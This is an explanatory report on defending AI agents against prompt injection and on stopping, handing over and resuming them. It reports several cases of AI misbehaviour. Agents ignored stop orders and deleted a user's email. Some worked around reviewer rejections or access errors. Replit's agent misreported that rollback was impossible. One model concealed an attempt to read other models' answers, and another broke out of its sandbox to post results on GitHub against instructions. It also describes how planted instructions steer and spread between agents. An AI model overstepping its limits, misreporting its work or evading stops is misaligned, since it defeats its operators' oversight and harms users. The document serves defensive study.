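Many published defences have proved much weaker than they first appeared. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 of them in 2025. The defences changed the prompt, trained the model on known attacks, used a detector, or relied on a secret the attacker was assumed not to know. The original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of them. The team used automated methods that improved an attack after each failure, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. These attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

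Four of the 12 defenses were detectors. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The automated attacker could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker usually can't see. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. The attack success rates apply to models and products that are now old, but the study is still a good reason to distrust any test that uses a fixed list of attacks.

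Repeated attempts also made prompt injection much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with 10 attempts and 63% with 100.

Newer models do much better. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 against attackers who had refined their methods over many attempts. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, a setting that lets it reason at length before acting:

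| Setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios (probe) |
| Using a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario (probe) |
| Using a web browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None (auto mode) |

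The share of attempts that succeed understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. Even with the probe, at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded in a tenth of the coding scenarios. But real attackers rarely get 200 attempts at the same target, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results from Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect attacks, but their results are hard to compare because they used different sets of attacks. On a set of 1,130 attacks, Anthropic estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 1,810 attacks, OpenAI reports attack success rates of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the figure for Sol differs by seven points between the two sets, the 2.0% and 8.5% figures do not show how Claude Opus 5 and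 GPT-6 Astra compare. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode.

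The models seem to account for most of the resistance to attacks, rather than auto mode. With permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, attacks on the Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, not against any of the models tested. The test also left out the safeguards built into each company's browser extensions, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its mode.

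If the 720 attempts were independent, the absence of any successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the attempts included 10 runs of each of the 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If each scenario counts only once, the limit rises to about 4%, and even that applies only to attacks similar to those in the test. Later that August, a researcher reported succeeding against Opus 5 in auto mode with attacks outside the test set, in a small number of runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026).

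A low success rate can still matter when many agents read the same text. If a planted instruction works 0.2% of the time and 1,000 agents read it, two of them will follow it on average. Even so, models have become better at resisting planted text, so fewer alarms come from an agent that an attacker is actually steering. This is another reason not to take over at every content alarm.

### Why approving the next step is not enough

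When both the content and the action show signs of prompt injection, the developer could refuse the suspicious email and let the agent continue, approving each further step herself. The argument against this has several premises, some stronger than others.

The planted text stays in the context window even if a person rejects the email it led the agent to propose. If the harness later compacts the conversation, the summary may keep the instruction but omit that it came from a stranger. The measurements show that models usually ignore planted text, but that is much less reassuring once the agent has proposed what the stranger wanted.

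The instruction may also have spread beyond the conversation. Some agents save notes for later sessions, and a note saying that customer lists must go to an outside address for verification would look like the agent's own knowledge the next time it started. The maintenance agent has no such memory, but it has a command line and could have written the instruction to a file. An instruction could also spread through helper agents. In auto mode, a classifier reviews a helper's full history before its results go back to the main agent because, Anthropic explains, something the helper read may have compromised it partway through. If an agent cannot save anything or start helpers, the problem ends with the conversation.

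A planted instruction can shape both the agent's action and its explanation, because the model produces them from the same context. A person who approves an action often relies on that explanation, such as "sending the list to the verification service, as requested". Auto mode keeps such explanations from its classifier, and they can mislead a person too. An approver could instead check the command, the recipient and the original email, but she would then be investigating the whole run and might as well have control of it.

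Each approval covers only one action. If the developer refuses it, the agent proposes another, and an attacker may divide their goal into steps that each look harmless. The attack can succeed if the developer makes a single mistake.

Approval assumes that the agent is trying to do the user's task, though perhaps badly. Once there is good evidence that the agent is following somebody else, each later proposal needs as much scrutiny as the one already refused. If a person takes over, nobody has to judge those proposals. A new run of the same model is still as reliable as the first run was before it opened the email, provided the new run has never seen the planted text and has no notes from the old one.

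### Warning the agent and letting it continue

Auto mode does the opposite and lets the agent continue after warning it about suspicious content. Anthropic argues that ending the session at every false alarm would make long tasks impractical, while an agent that can continue loses only one retry when the classifier wrongly blocks an action. To succeed, an attack still has to get past the probe, steer the agent despite any warning, and produce an action that looks safe to a classifier that has never seen the planted text.

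The test results support this for cases where the only sign is in the content. In the coding tests on Opus 5, adding the probe cut the rate of successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18% without anyone taking over. That may be enough protection for a programmer whose work is under version control and whose agent holds no valuable credentials.

A warning is less reliable once the agent has acted against it. If the agent proposes to email the customer list to the stranger despite the probe's warning, that warning has failed. Blocking the email but letting the agent continue would leave only the classifier to stop the next attempt.

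Agents do not always accept a refusal, even when nobody is attacking them. In one test, OpenAI started the agents just after an automatic reviewer had rejected an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a restriction in the working environment, such as an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes situations, without planted instructions or the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so the figures do not measure how often a hijacked agent would persist.

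A company can sometimes avoid choosing between warning and takeover. If its detector scans an email before the agent reads it, the harness can send a suspicious email to a person instead. The email then never enters the agent's context, so the agent can continue with other customers while somebody checks it. With the figures used earlier, people would read about 400 harmless messages for every nine malicious ones, and a tenth malicious message would reach the agent undetected.

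## Stopping the agent without causing more damage

The first step in every takeover is to stop the agent. It may carry on after someone types "stop" into its chat, and interrupting a half-finished operation can itself cause damage.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let OpenClaw, an open-source agent on her Mac mini, go through her email (her account is reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which condensed the agent's history and dropped her instruction.

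When OpenClaw started deleting emails from Yue's inbox, she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Her screenshot shows that the agent kept running commands, one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* that she had to run to the computer and kill the processes there. Ahmed (2026) writes in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue admitted to a "rookie mistake".

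Accounts of the loss differ. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that it deleted and archived hundreds, while the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* mentions only an attempt to delete. One command in the screenshot refers to moving mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover much of it.

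OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains how the software handles messages that arrive while the agent is working. By default, it adds them to the prompt the next time it calls the model. Any command already running finishes first, and the model may or may not follow the message. But if the user sends one of a few exact phrases on its own, the software aborts the run without calling the model.

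All three of Yue's orders are on the current list of phrases, but at least two seem to be recent additions. OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" in version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Willison's post, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Judging by the dates, her messages probably reached the model as ordinary text. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her a plain "stop" would have worked.

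A longer list of stop phrases helps, but a frightened user may type something that isn't on it, such as "leave my mail alone". A stop button or a switch at the gate is more reliable because it doesn't depend on wording. In 42 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, an attempt to stop an agent or transfer control to a person failed. In one, an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending out field technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. People who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, for example through an administrator or a second device.

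### From the alarm to the handover

Suppose an alarm goes off at 14:00 while the maintenance agent is merging customer records. The agent has started a helper agent to check addresses and has scheduled a cleanup job for that night.

The developer first sets the gate to refuse every new write. This is quick, changes no data and is easy to reverse if the alarm is false. But the gate only checks calls before they start, so if the agent has already launched a script that merges pairs of customers one after another, the script keeps running.

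She then looks for operations already under way, such as a running script, an open database command or queued emails, and decides whether to abort, finish or reverse each one. A script that could make more wrong merges has to stop immediately.

Helper agents and scheduled jobs can keep running after the agent that created them stops, and restarting the computer does not reliably end them. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that after its central program restarts, recently interrupted helpers resume automatically from their saved conversations. The chat's stop command also cancels an agent's helpers and reports how many it failed to stop, but one of the narrower abort functions leaves them running. Scheduled jobs also survive a restart because the program stores them on disk, according to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*. The developer should therefore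 switch off each job by name, then check that no helper is still running.

Next she withdraws the agent's credentials. She does this after settling the operations under way, because an operation that loses its login halfway may end in an unintended state. Changing a password is often not enough, because database connections that are already open usually stay open, and some access tokens work until they expire. NHIMG, an identity-security site, warns that the agent may also have exchanged one credential for another before the withdrawal began. She therefore closes the open connections and searches the logs for logins and tokens the agent obtained.

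Once the agent can no longer act, she takes a snapshot of the database and the server's files as they are. Repairs overwrite data, and she may need the damaged version to work out which orders customers placed after the merges. She also saves the agent's full conversation before the harness compacts or discards it.

Finally, she copies the logs to storage that the agent's credentials cannot change. Sending logs there from the start is safer, because an agent with access to the server could have altered them before the alarm. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance to record every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter.

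Under the same guidance, the company contains the agent on four layers at once: it revokes credentials and suspends sessions; blocks outgoing traffic; disables tools and freezes the agent's state; and restricts data access while logging more. Automatic cut-offs suspend the agent without waiting for a person to confirm, but the company still has to decide beforehand what happens to half-finished operations.

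### Abort, finish or roll back

Whether to abort an operation, finish it or roll it back depends on what stopping partway would leave half finished and on whether the user wanted the operation at all.

Aborting is safe if the system discards unfinished work. A database does this for changes grouped in one transaction, so if the connection breaks before the transaction commits, none of them takes effect. Finishing is better if the halfway state is worse than both the original and the finished state, as when an agent is partway through upgrading a server's operating system. Rolling back requires a tested reversal procedure, and it makes more changes while nobody fully understands the situation.

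A transfer between two banks takes two separate transactions, one at each bank. Suppose an agent is paying a supplier $2,000. Bank A has taken the money out of the company's account, and the agent has asked bank B to add it to the supplier's account, but somebody stops the agent before an answer arrives. Either the request got lost, or bank B added the money and only the answer is missing.

| What the person does | If the $2,000 had not arrived | If it had arrived |
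|---|---|---|
| Aborts and leaves everything as it is | A $3,000, B $1,000: $2,000 is missing | A $3,000, B $3,000: correct |
| Finishes by sending the $2,000 to B again | A $3,000, B $3,000: correct | A $3,000, B $5,000: B has $2,000 too much |
| Rolls back by returning the $2,000 to A | A $5,000, B $1,000: correctly cancelled | A $5,000, B $3,000: $2,000 too much in total |

Each choice goes wrong in one of the two cases, so the person should first ask bank B whether it received this transfer, quoting its reference number, and make no further payment until the bank answers. When the money has not arrived, she sends it if the company owes it and has it returned to A if the payment was a mistake or an attacker's idea. If an unwanted payment has already arrived, she needs the supplier's or the bank's cooperation to get it back.

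### Why a retry can repeat the damage

A request is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a postcode to a particular value is idempotent, but adding $2,000 to a balance is not. Deleting customer 2207 is idempotent too, whereas a command to delete the 100 oldest customers removes another 100 each time it runs.

An idempotency key can make a payment safe to repeat. The paying software gives the transfer a unique number before the first attempt, and bank B stores that number with the result. If another request arrives with the same number, bank B returns the stored result and moves no money. Sending the $2,000 again would then leave $3,000 in each account, whether or not the first request got through. The protection fails if the second attempt uses a new number, which can happen when an agent restarts and plans the task from scratch.

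Much software retries failed requests automatically, and a stop can look like any other failure. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends separating failures worth retrying from the rest, limiting retries, and escalating to a fallback or a person when the retries run out. The gate should report a stop as a failure that no program may retry, and the person taking over should hold any requests still in a queue. Duplicate messages from other services can also cause actions to be repeated. OpenClaw's February release notes include a fix for duplicate notifications from a phone service that could trigger the same side effects again.

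AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* advises making every step idempotent, so that an agent can resume from its last completed checkpoint. This is a problem if bank B does not answer, because the system has no record of whether the step is complete. Someone has to find out before the work resumes.

Even an idempotent request can do harm after a repair. Moving customer 2207's orders to customer 1184 twice has the same result as moving them once. But if the developer moves the orders back at 14:20 and a delayed retry runs at 14:25, they end up with the wrong customer again. She should make sure no retry is pending before she begins repairs.

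### How the reason for the stop changes the order

The gate refuses new writes in every case, but what the person does next depends on which condition caused the takeover:

| Reason for the takeover | Do first | Do next | Danger of a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tested rollback | Preserve the present state | Settle operations under way, then withdraw credentials | A cleanup destroys the only good copy |
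| Privileged request | Withdraw the agent's authority | Save the logs and look for new logins and jobs | The agent uses its remaining rights to get around the stop |
| Suspected injection | Cut outgoing network access and credentials | Save the suspect content, the conversation and the logs | Data leaves the company |

When the agent proposes to delete 1,900 customers, the gate holds the command, so the data is still intact. The developer takes a snapshot before she changes anything, including the agent's setup. She also pauses the automatic removal of old backups. If the agent has already damaged some records, every new nightly backup will contain the damage, and the system may delete the last good backup to make room.

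The agent asked to take the administrator's password from a settings file, which suggests that it has already found the file and may have read it. If it has, withdrawing the agent's own login is not enough, so the developer also changes the administrator's password. She does both before saving the logs and searching for anything the agent created with rights she did not know it had.

When the developer suspects prompt injection, she cuts the agent's network connection immediately, even if this leaves an operation half finished, because nobody can recall a customer list once it has left the company. She finishes or reverses the operation later with her own credentials. The block should still allow traffic to the separate log storage so that the incident continues to be recorded.

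She also has to save the suspicious email in its original form, including the headers that record its route, somewhere no agent reads. Otherwise another agent that processes the mailbox, or one she asks to investigate, could follow the same instructions. Nobody should start a new agent from the snapshot, because it also contains the email.

If more than one condition applies, the person taking over should cut the agent's network access and revoke its credentials before taking the snapshot, because both steps are quick and leave the stored data unchanged.

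### When the agent was keeping a service running

Stopping an agent causes delays for customers who depend on it. Suppose the spare-parts company has a second agent that releases 20 orders an hour to the warehouse, and an employee can release eight an hour by hand. During a four-hour stop, 80 orders come in, the employee releases 32, and 48 customers have to wait. Three employees could keep up, but only if they know how to do the work and have access to the order system.

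Saul (2026), who manages AWS's incident response team for customers, recommends working out before an incident what a company can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. The spare-parts company could stop the maintenance agent without stopping the warehouse agent if the two have separate credentials. If one agent did both jobs, the company might block its changes to customer records and let it continue releasing orders. Blocking only some actions would be too risky after a suspected injection, because the planted text could influence either kind of action.

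AWS advises companies to have fallback systems and staff ready to keep essential operations running while agents are offline. For the warehouse, the fallback could be a simple program that releases only orders that are paid for and in stock, and leaves the rest to an employee. AWS also suggests switching to alternative models or reducing service, and telling users when quality suffers. After a prompt injection, another model would be a poor fallback if it read the same mailbox.

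Switching everything off is unsafe for some services. The Digital Transformation Agency wants shutdown and recovery mechanisms to restore the "last known safe state". If an agent adjusts the cooling in a server room, that state might be a fixed temperature setting that kept the equipment safe before the agent changed it. That setting has to take effect before the agent stops, or at least before the room overheats.

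### Rehearsing the stop

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written procedures for running critical work by hand when agents fail. Each runbook should state what triggers it, the manual steps, the credentials they require, whom to call, how long the work should take and when automated operation may resume. AWS advises starting with the processes that would do the most harm if interrupted.

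Its example triggers are an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and a complete outage for 5 minutes. With clear thresholds, staff don't have to debate whether the situation is serious enough. These triggers suit an agent that has broken down but not one that is doing harm, because an agent can delete a database without producing an error. The takeover conditions need their own triggers, and the gate should act on these immediately.

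AWS considers it especially dangerous to store a runbook in a system that depends on the failed agents. It recommends storing the runbook in an independent location and keeping offline copies. The spare-parts company could keep a printed copy next to the developer's desk and another with the sales manager.

AWS also warns against procedures that only one or two people can carry out. The company has this problem because it has only one developer. The sales manager should at least be able to stop the agent, start the fallback and call an outside database specialist. The developer could give her a switch that blocks writes and disables the agent's login, using credentials the agent cannot access.

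AWS recommends that staff talk through the procedures every quarter and carry them out twice a year outside production. In one drill, the developer could let a test agent change records in a copy of the database, with a helper agent and a scheduled job running. The sales manager would try to stop the test agent while the developer timed her. The developer would then restart the server and check whether anything resumed. Because permissions in the test environment may differ from the real ones, the company should also try the switch on the real agent at a quiet time, with no operation under way.

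## Handing the work to a person, and returning it to an agent

When the agent stops, the customer database is still half cleaned. Somebody has to find out what the agent did, decide what to do about it and finish the work.

### The handover record

The person who takes over needs a handover record with nine fields. At the spare-parts company, software could fill in nearly all of them:

| Field | What it contains | Where it comes from |
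|---|---|---|
| Original request | The user's own words, with any conditions | Saved conversation |
| Reason for the stop | The condition that applied, and the evidence for it | Gate's log |
| Completed actions | Every write, with its time and result | Gate's log, compared with the database |
| Uncertain actions | Writes that started but returned no result | Calls without an answer in the log |
| Proposed action | The exact command or message, with attachments | The tool call the gate is holding |
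| Affected systems | Databases, mailboxes, helper agents, scheduled jobs | Credentials and running processes |
| State of rollback | What the company can restore, and when somebody last tested it | Test reports |
| Untrusted sources | Outside emails, web pages and files the agent read | Log of reads |
| Deadline | When the work is due, and what a delay would cost | The user |

Actions with uncertain outcomes need their own field because repeating one can do as much damage as forgetting it, as with the transfer between two banks. The description of the proposed action must be exact because a phrase such as "verifying customer data" would hide the attached customer list.

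*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a shorter handover package, sent by a program that watches an agent and calls a person when the agent repeats itself or takes too long. The package contains the conversation, the original request, partial results, the state of the task and a summary of the agent's reasoning. In Xu's test, the watched agent succeeded in 83.6% of runs and an unwatched one in 75.8%. But only three of the 517 watched runs ended in a handover, and one of those succeeded, so handovers cannot explain the gain. The runs were also probably simulations, because they lasted about a tenth of a millisecond on average, far too short for a language model to produce any output.

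An agent's summary is still useful because nobody can read hundreds of tool calls in a hurry, but it may be wrong or incomplete. Replit's agent told its user that rollback was impossible when it in fact worked. In a case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, a model tried to reach other models' private answers on an evaluation system. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* reports that the model never mentioned the attempt and revealed only a few isolated steps of it. After a prompt injection, the attacker's text may also have shaped the summary.

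Software should build the record from logs that the agent cannot change. Any summary the agent adds should go at the end, marked as unverified, with a reference to the log entry behind each claim. The logs show that the agent sent a command, but finding out what the command did requires checking the database.

### How a requirement becomes a suggestion

A summary can mention every important fact and still mislead the reader about what to do. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied how this happens when one agent hands work to another. Their tasks were invented office requests, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log, each with a condition that had to be met before the agent could act. In one, an agent had to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the required security approval was missing.

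Each run had three stages. First, a model with all the documents identified the obstacle. In the next call, a model wrote a handoff. Another model then read the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy, and chose an action. In the supplier task, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The last model acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

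The main test had 1,296 runs with six model configurations, and the first model had identified the obstacle correctly in all of them. Sun and colleagues varied how the handoff came about. These are some of the results:

| How the handoff was written | Requirement lost its force | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle copied across directly | 0% | 0% |
| Short summary with a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
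| Obstacle fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summary of a summary | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The most damaged handoffs did not lead to the largest number of forbidden actions. A handoff can therefore be bad even when the outcome is safe, and whoever works from the same document next may be less careful.

Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by restoring four facts: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can settle it, and what the agent may safely do meanwhile. The next agent recognised the obstacle in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to none. When the repair left out only the explicit stop, recognition was 40.6% and forbidden actions were 7.0%. Telling the agent to check for authorisation, without repairing the handoffs, cut forbidden actions to 1.6%.

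These rates do not predict how often real handoffs fail, because Sun and colleagues deliberately introduced pressures such as deadlines and repeated assurances of low risk. They also told the receiving agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, so a weakened requirement was likely to lead to a forbidden action. The rates also varied widely by model. Across all conditions in the main test, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while one configuration of DS-V4-Pro did so in 58.3% of runs.

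The biggest limitation in applying this to a takeover is that an agent, not a person, received the handoff. The developer could question the word "formality" or phone whoever gives approvals, though she might also accept the word if she was in a hurry. Including the four facts takes almost no effort, so the handover record should include them next to the reason for the stop. For the suspicious email, the facts are that no mail may be sent, the developer must inspect the mailbox first, only she can lift the ban, and the agent may do nothing until she does.

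### Evidence from hospitals and cars

Hospitals have better evidence on handovers between people. I-PASS is a method doctors use to hand over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) compared care before and after nine North American children's hospitals introduced a handoff program. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, while unpreventable harm hardly changed. Handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

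The study had no randomised control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the 30% improvement. The hospitals also introduced training, observation and feedback with the method, so the effect of the structure alone is unknown. A company that only gives its staff a form should not expect the same result.

The receiver's summary is the part of a hospital handover most worth copying. If the developer says, "300 merges finished, one uncertain, no mail may go out," a colleague with the record can notice what she missed. In a hospital, the departing doctor can also answer questions. An agent can answer them too, but if it may be following an attacker's instructions, the developer has no reason to trust its answers.

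Research on partly automated cars deals with a more sudden handover. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people riding in a simulated car at 70 miles an hour to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that after taking the wheel, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

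UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for cars that keep their lane and distance automatically on motorways. When such a car signals the driver to take over, it must keep driving while it waits for a response. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the signal before it begins stopping, unless something has failed severely. The slowest people in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed more than 10 seconds to take over.

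None of these times applies to agents, because steering is a practised skill, whereas the developer has to reconstruct hours of work she did not do. But a company can still learn from the spread of the results that it should plan for a slow response, and that a person who has the controls may not yet understand the situation. It should run a drill to measure how long a person takes from the alarm to the first correct decision.

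Once a database agent has stopped, the developer can usually read the whole record before she changes anything. An agent that keeps a service running is an exception and needs a fallback, just as a car on a motorway needs a safe way to stop.

### Takeoverability

Whether a person can take over depends largely on preparations made before the agent starts. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, call a system "human-takeoverable" if people can stop, reproduce, roll back, hand off and recover its agents' tasks. They use the related term "takeoverability" for how well a system supports a formal transfer of responsibility from one person to another, measured by whether the new person can identify the current approved version of the system, get the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents, restore service and take on the job's duties.

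Wang and Liu distinguish takeoverability from "anchor-absence resilience", which is whether the system can continue safely, reduce its functions or wait while the responsible person is temporarily away. If the gate keeps the agent stopped while the developer is on a flight, the spare-parts company can cope with her absence, but its takeoverability is poor if she resigns and nobody else knows the database password.

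According to Wang and Liu, a high degree of automation creates neither property. Both require people to put critical knowledge, permissions and emergency procedures somewhere outside the responsible person's head. Their paper is theoretical, with no scale for takeoverability and no evidence that companies with more of it recover faster, but its definition of takeoverability can serve as a checklist for a drill.

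They also propose that each agent task should have a contract stating its goal, context, scope, permissions, budget and acceptance criteria, when the agent must stop, and how it hands over. A company that writes such contracts can fill in several fields of the handover record before anything goes wrong. When she assigns the task, the sales manager would name the deadline and the person to call, so she wouldn't have to do so while the gate is holding a suspicious email.

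### Accepting the takeover

Responsibility for the task transfers when a named person explicitly accepts it, for example by pressing a button that records her name and the time. Until then, even if an alert has been sent, the sales manager who assigned the task remains responsible for it, and the gate keeps the agent stopped.

The person needs the skill to judge the situation and working access to the affected systems. The sales manager can tell whether two customers are the same person but cannot repair a database, and an outside specialist who could repair it may have no login. The company should set up emergency access in advance, with credentials that the agent cannot reach.

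The procedure for finding someone can be short:

```
on TAKEOVER:
    refuse every write by the agent
    create the handover record
    repeat:
        for person in call_list:
            notify(person)
            wait up to 10 minutes
            if person accepts:
                record the name and the time
                return
```

The loop never restarts the agent, so if nobody answers all weekend, the agent stays stopped. A company that cannot tolerate this needs more people on the list or a safer fallback.

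Wang and Liu distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In the first, a qualified person exists but has not yet accepted the work, so the company has to wait or call again. In the second, nobody has the authority, perhaps because the only qualified employee has left, so more calls will not help and management has to appoint someone.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert concerns one of OpenAI's own models in training or testing, the company's safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty leads to a pause, as it does under the takeover rule, but the activity can continue during those 30 minutes.

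In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. Eighteen minutes is fast for an investigation, but deleting PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a gate for an agent with access to valuable data should stop the agent before alerting a person.

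OpenAI has since added a central switch called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output. A decision to stop a job takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, requests to the most advanced research models are blocked until it works again, and OpenAI planned to extend this to its other research. The spare-parts company's gate also blocks requests if it fails.

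### What the person can do

The person who has taken over has four main options, and she may need more than one of them.

She can refuse the proposed action and end the task. This is an appropriate response to the agent's request for the administrator's password if the invoices show that the customers are not duplicates. Refusing does not repair anything the agent has already done, so she still has to deal with the actions recorded as completed or uncertain. She should also tell the sales manager that the work will not be finished.

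She can do the remaining work by hand, which makes sense if there is little left or it is urgent. She should use her own login so that the log shows who made each change. Working by hand avoids the agent's errors, but she can make her own when deleting customer records late in the evening, so she needs a tested rollback as much as the agent did.

She can create and test a rollback before anyone makes the change. For the 1,900 proposed deletions, that means checking that the nightly backup can be restored. If it can, the original reason for the takeover no longer applies, although the proposal may still be wrong.

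Finally, she can treat the matter as a security incident, which means preserving the evidence, finding out what the attacker's text reached, and looking for the same text elsewhere. If personal data has leaked, EU law generally requires the company to notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The developer should not close the incident just because the gate stopped one email, since an earlier one may have got through.

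### When an agent may resume

Returning work to an agent can be worthwhile. *ProSoftArena* measured what happened when experts corrected agents in a code editor and then handed back control. On the harder tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 26.7% to 73.3%, with an average of 2.9 interventions that took 47.5 seconds in total. The weaker Qwen2.5-VL went from 6.7% to 66.7%. When the agents had to ask for help, the rates were 33.3% for GPT-5 and 13.3% for Qwen2.5-VL.

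The percentages suggest there were only about 15 harder tasks. The experts may also have done much of the work themselves, since a person working alone needed an average of 83 seconds to complete a task of this level across all the benchmark's programs. The agents had made only ordinary mistakes, so the experts could safely return control at once.

After a takeover under the rule, four conditions should hold before an agent resumes.

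The cause the person found includes both the malicious email the agent read and the fact that one agent read strangers' mail, had access to the whole customer table and could send messages. If she had not found it, she could still have given an agent work in which the suspected cause cannot arise, such as a task without a mailbox.

The new run starts with clean memory and context, without the old conversation or a summary of it. The developer deletes or inspects any notes, files and scheduled jobs the old run left behind, then writes a new brief. The experiment by Sun and colleagues applies more directly here than to the takeover, because an agent receives this handoff. In the brief, the developer should tell the agent not to merge customers with different dates of birth, and the gate should enforce that rule.

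The brief must also reflect what changed while a person was in charge. Wang and Liu propose that when an accepted fact changes, each task that relied on it should do one of six things: continue, keep exploring without submitting its results for acceptance, load the new facts, make a new plan, repeat its checks or stop. A task that relies on the old list of 1,900 duplicates should do one of the last three, because some of those customers no longer need merging and others may have changed their addresses.

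The agent gets new credentials, limited to the remaining work and valid only for as long as that work should take. The old login stays off, even though reusing it would be easier, because someone may have copied it and it gave the agent too many rights.

The last condition is a limited trial. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent cases, its true error rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 correct merges, this upper limit is about 9.5%. The agent would need 299 correct merges in a row to bring it below 1%. A short trial can therefore reveal a serious fault, but it can't justify removing supervision.

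Wang and Liu describe how an agent's freedom can shrink in steps when something goes wrong, from acting automatically to acting with approval, then to reading only, and finally to a full stop. A return could reverse these steps, with a person deciding on each one. The developer must also state that she is giving the task back, and the sales manager must explicitly accept responsibility for it again.

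### OpenAI's restored model

OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale when it paused and then restored internal access to a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods, as described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Earlier models that ran into a restriction "would simply stop and return to the user", as NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes the company, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

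In one case, researchers told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The Indian Express reports that the model spent more than an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

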